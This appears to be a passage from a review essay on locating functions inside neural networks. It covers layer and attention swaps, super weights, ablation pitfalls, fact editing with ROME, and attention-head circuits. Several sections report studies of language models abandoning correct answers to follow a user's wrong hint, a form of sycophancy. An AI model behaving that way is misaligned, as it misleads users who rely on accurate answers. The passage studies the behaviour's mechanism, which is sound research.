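| Layer 4 deleted | 0 | 0.9x |
| Any other layer deleted | x | 0.9x |
| Average loss over the ten single deletions | 0.1x | 0.1x |

Swapping layers has no effect in either network, and deletion does the same average damage in both, so neither measure distinguishes them. Only the layer-by-layer results show that the first network has a module for the job and the second does not.

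### Swapping parts between two versions of a model

Exchanging parts between two versions of a model can give better evidence of where information sits. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied why language models give up a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B". They measured a model's susceptibility, which is how much the hint raises the probability of the wrong option.

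One comparison used two successive versions each of Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, open models whose developers published checkpoints from several stages of training. The earlier version of each model had finished direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The later version had also gone through a final stage of reinforcement learning (RL). On one set of questions with hints of varying strength, the RL stage raised susceptibility to the hints by about 7.5 percentage points in Tulu and 7.4 in OLMo.

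The researchers then ran each version with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, 10 to 15 in Tulu and 12 to 17 in OLMo. Attention patterns are the numbers that set how much information each token takes from every other token. Unlike in a layer swap, the layers' weights stayed in place. M is the fraction of the gap in susceptibility that the exchange closes. If the DPO version has a susceptibility of 0.30 and the RL version 0.40, and the exchange raises the DPO version to 0.37, M is 0.7. A negative M means the exchange widened the gap.

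| Layers whose attention patterns change | M in Tulu (two directions) | M in OLMo (two directions) |
|---|---|---|
| Six middle layers | 0.72, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.62 |
| Layer 17 alone | 0.68, 0.64 | – |
| Six middle layers and layer 17 | 0.88, 0.89 | – |
| Three layers above the middle band that contain "reader" heads | −0.29, −0.27 | 0.53, 0.52 |
| Each of twenty random six-layer sets | between −0.3 and 0.3 | between −0.3 and 0.3 |

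Reader heads are attention heads that attend mostly to the letter of the suggested option. The main "writer" head, in layer 17 of Tulu, strongly affects the answer but attends mostly to other tokens.

The random sets are a weaker control than they appear. The rule set in advance required the middle band to move behaviour more than twice as much as any control. Tulu failed it because two of the first random sets included layer 17 and closed 63% to 74% of the gap. The researchers then drew twenty new sets that excluded the middle band, the reader layers and layer 17. The experiment therefore distinguishes a region of about ten layers from the rest of the network, but it doesn't distinguish the middle band's six layers from the others in that region. The effects of the middle band and layer 17 also overlap. They would close about 140% of Tulu's gap if they added up, but together they close 88%,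 as one would expect if the band acts partly through layer 17.

M also measures only what the last stage of training changed. If both versions rely equally on some other layer, exchanging that layer's patterns has no effect, however important the layer is. An attention pattern in layer 12 depends on everything the donor model computed in layers 0 to 11, so the difference may have arisen before the exchanged layers.

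Gupta and colleagues also copied the first twelve layers of Tulu's first fine-tuned version into its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. In chat format, the base model then gave the suggested wrong answer on 90% of hinted prompts, up from 21%, compared with 80% for the fine-tuned version. Copying only the feed-forward steps of the first two layers raised the base model's rate to 57%. The transplant probably worked without realigning neurons because both models come from the same starting weights.

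The location of the behaviour therefore depends on the question being asked. Early layers carry much of the difference between the base model and its fine-tuned version, and middle layers carry most of the difference between the last two stages. The attention heads involved in the behaviour are mostly in layers 15 to 20. Copying the base model's query and output weights for six of these heads into the fine-tuned model left its rate of wrong answers almost unchanged, at 81% to 82% compared with 80%, so those weights can't explain the difference between the two versions.

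### Single weights that a model cannot lose

A model can also depend heavily on very small parts. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, not far above the 29% or so expected from guessing, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. When they instead kept this weight and removed 7,000 of the other largest weights, accuracy fell by less than one point.

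The critical weight, called a super weight, is in the last matrix of the feed-forward step in layer 2 (counting from 0). It multiplies a hidden value that is already large, which adds an enormous number to one position of the residual stream. The skip connections carry this number through all the later layers at the same size. Without the weight, the number shrinks by 75%, and the model assigns more probability to common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with 81% probability, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9%.

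This result does not show where the model keeps its knowledge. The enormous number has the same size and position whatever the prompt, so it can't carry information about the prompt. It works more like a constant that the later layers rely on. Restoring the number but not the weight recovered only a little over 40% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must have other effects too. The weight is also not a module in the usual sense, because removing it damages almost everything the model does rather than one function.

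In Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, the super weight is in layer 1. Moving that layer could cut the weight off from the large input it amplifies, which may be one reason swapping early layers does so much damage. The swap experiments did not measure this.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the published super weights in five models and confirmed the collapse in all of them. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but its accuracy on multiple-choice school science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

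Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two very large weights in five other models and found no measurable effect, which they take as evidence that the phenomenon is not universal. But they chose these weights by size alone, and Yu and colleagues had already shown that most large weights are expendable. Yu and colleagues had found the critical ones by looking for spikes in the activations.

A broader search suggests that such dependence is common. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added noise to a model's input, ranked its units by how strongly their activations changed, and silenced them in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Most of the units they found are outputs of feed-forward steps, so silencing one removes a single number that a layer adds to the stream. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, silencing between 3 and 45 units was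 enough. Silencing three units in Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity from 10 to about 22,000. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, one of the models in which Subramanian and colleagues saw no effect, it took 11 units, so removing two weights might have done little even if they had been the right ones.

Removing larger groups of selected weights also does more damage than removing random ones. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that removing a chosen 3% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights raised its English perplexity from 7.7 to 15,738, while removing a random 3% raised it to 8.4. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) finds that removing a very small number of selected experts from these models sharply reduces output quality, particularly in mathematics.

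### Why most single neurons seem not to matter

Older work seems to point the other way. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) silenced units in three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet. According to the summary in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), most neurons had little impact on accuracy.

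The main question was whether units that respond to one class are especially important. For each unit, the researchers took its average activation on its favourite class, a, and on all other classes, b, and calculated

(a − b)/(a + b).

The selectivity score is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. In the digit network, the correlation between this score and the damage from removing the unit was only 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. A unit that responds only to cats is easy to interpret, but the network may not need it to recognise cats.

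Morcos and colleagues also found that how much a network depends on individual units varies with what it has learned. Networks trained on randomly relabelled images, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy much faster as units were removed than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks with the same design, trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images were more robust to losing units than the five that did worst.

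These findings are compatible with super weights. If 3 units in a million are critical, a test of 1,000 random units has only about a 0.3% chance of including one, so it will usually show no effect. Similarly, removing the 7,000 large weights from Llama-7B, a language model, did little harm. Most of a network can be expendable while a few parts are indispensable, and neither fact shows where a particular function is located.

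### How ablation misjudges a part

Researchers often use ablation, the removal or silencing of a part, to measure how much that part contributes. Removing parts one at a time can badly understate their importance. Qin and colleagues silenced every combination of the four critical units in each of two Llama models and measured perplexity:

| Units silenced | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
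| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | about 1,590,000 | about 387,000 |

If the damage from removing each of the four units separately added up, the smaller model's perplexity would reach 19.6. Someone who tested only single units would rank all four as nearly irrelevant. The results fit redundancy better than the tightly coupled circuit Qin and colleagues describe, in which each unit depends on the others. If each unit needed the rest, losing one would disable all four, but any one of them is enough to keep the model working.

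Self-repair has a similar effect, because the drop in performance then measures the part's contribution minus the compensation by later components. Removing groups of parts together helps to reveal redundancy, and holding later components fixed helps to reveal self-repair.

Training with dropout can encourage a network to store the same information in several places. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that these copies would protect against the loss of units, but that training would not favour more copies than the dropout rate requires. As they predicted, networks that had memorised random labels lost little accuracy until the share of silenced units passed the rate used in training, and then deteriorated quickly. A test that stopped below that rate would have missed how much the networks depended on those units.

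Ablation can also overstate a part's importance to the task, because it only measures how much one particular set of trained weights depends on that part. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that ablation silences a unit in a network that was trained with that unit present. Had the unit been absent from the start, the rest of the network might have learned to do without it, as Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks largely did when trained without most of their blocks.

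The result also depends on what replaces the missing activation. Morcos and colleagues found that, in their CIFAR-10 networks, substituting a unit's average value did significantly more damage than substituting zero. This may be because many ReLU units often output exactly zero and rarely output their average.

### Layer numbers as labels

A layer number refers to both a set of weights and a position, so it doesn't identify a function very precisely. Swapping layers separates the weights from the position. When Lad and colleagues swapped layers, some early feed-forward steps behaved more like the steps they displaced, which suggests that part of what "layer 5" does comes from its position rather than its weights.

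Layer numbers also don't carry over well from one model to another. Gupta and colleagues looked for the attention layer that contributed most to following a wrong hint, by resetting each layer's output to its value without the hint. That layer was 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, 28 in Gemma-2-9B and 36 in Qwen2.5-14B. Alignment training left it unchanged in these three models but moved it in the other two, from 18 to 16 in Gemma-2-2b and from 19 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B. The samples were small, so some of the movement may be noise. Broad regions, such as the four stages that Lad and colleagues propose, can still be useful descriptions if readers don't treat their boundaries as exact.

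### Finding a fact and editing it

If a fact were stored in one layer, that layer should be the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters and 28 layers.

They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise and then restores parts of the computation, as in the Space Needle example. Here they restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. A layer's tracing score is the share of the probability lost to the noise that this restores. They also edited each fact with ROME, which slightly changes one feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer, such as that Paris is in Italy. They tried this at nine layers.

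Facts that tracing seemed to place in the edited layer were no easier to change than other facts. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing score and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing score raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of that contrast comes from how success was measured. ROME achieved 99% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Most of the variation must therefore come from failures at the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues report the same conclusion with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. In a task they designed to match tracing as closely as possible, the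 edit had to restore the true answer despite the noise. Tracing scores did predict success there, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

The result is less puzzling because each layer adds its output to the stream. Suppose the stored fact adds 3 to the score for "France", and an edit in another layer adds 5 to the score for "Italy". The answer changes even though the original fact is still in place. A successful edit therefore shows that the edited layer can override the old answer, but not that the layer stored it. For the same reason, the result doesn't show that causal tracing finds the wrong place.

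A weight's importance is also a poor guide to whether to train it. Subramanian and colleagues tried to improve OLMo-1B on school science questions by training only its largest weights, which they treat as super weights. Training 4,096 of these weights lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised it to 64.2%. The result for random weights comes from a single run, and all runs used the same learning rate, so a lower rate might have suited the sensitive weights better.

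### Circuits inside robust networks

Researchers who look for circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour, can reply that these results don't stop them from finding specific ones. Llama-3.1-8B is a good test case for this claim, because most of its neighbouring layers could replace each other with little effect in Garcia's tests.

In the instruction-tuned version of the same model, Gupta and colleagues found eight attention heads, out of 1,024, that largely control whether it follows a wrong hint. They first collected cases in which a hint had turned a correct answer into the suggested wrong one. They then replaced the outputs of these heads, at the last token only, with their outputs on the same question without the hint. This restored the correct answer in 92% of the test cases. The figure was 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, each with its own eight heads.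 Random sets of eight heads restored at most 8%. (In Llama, two in every ten test cases had also helped to select the heads, which may flatter its result.)

The heads mattered for more than one kind of hint. The researchers used four kinds, including a false earlier answer attributed to the model and an irrelevant fact about a wrong option. In the two models tested, they selected heads using three kinds and still reversed 60% to 98% of the changed answers on the fourth.

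Single-head ablation would have missed this circuit. The researchers also searched 40 to 50 heads in each of five models for one whose removal would stop the model from following hints. In four models, removing the best candidate lowered the rate of following hints by at most one percentage point more than removing a random head. In the fifth, OLMo-2-7B, removing one head lowered the rate from 58% to 48%, but it also lowered accuracy without a hint from 100% to 83%.

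The circuit is compatible with the model's tolerance of layer changes because the two tests measure different things. Garcia's distances average the damage over all predictions on general text. The circuit test compares two prompts that differ only in the hint, which cancels out everything the model does equally on both. A few heads can control that one difference even if most of the network's predictions would survive losing any one of those heads.

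Some models lack such a compact circuit. In Qwen2.5-14B, resetting the best eight heads reversed only 44% of the changed answers, and resetting the best sixteen reversed 58%. The heads also matter much less outside multiple-choice questions. When the models answered open trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, resetting the circuit reversed 15.6% of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1% in Llama, where resetting the best random set reversed 5.4%.

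How information travels between heads is harder to establish than which heads are involved. In Gemma-2-2b, resetting three early reader heads reversed 17 of 76 changed answers, but only one when the researchers held the writer heads at the outputs they had produced with the hint. Resetting three random heads from the same layers reversed ten answers, and only three with the writers held fixed. The writers evidently pass on information from many heads in that region, so the experiment is better evidence for the writers' role than for a dedicated connection from the readers.
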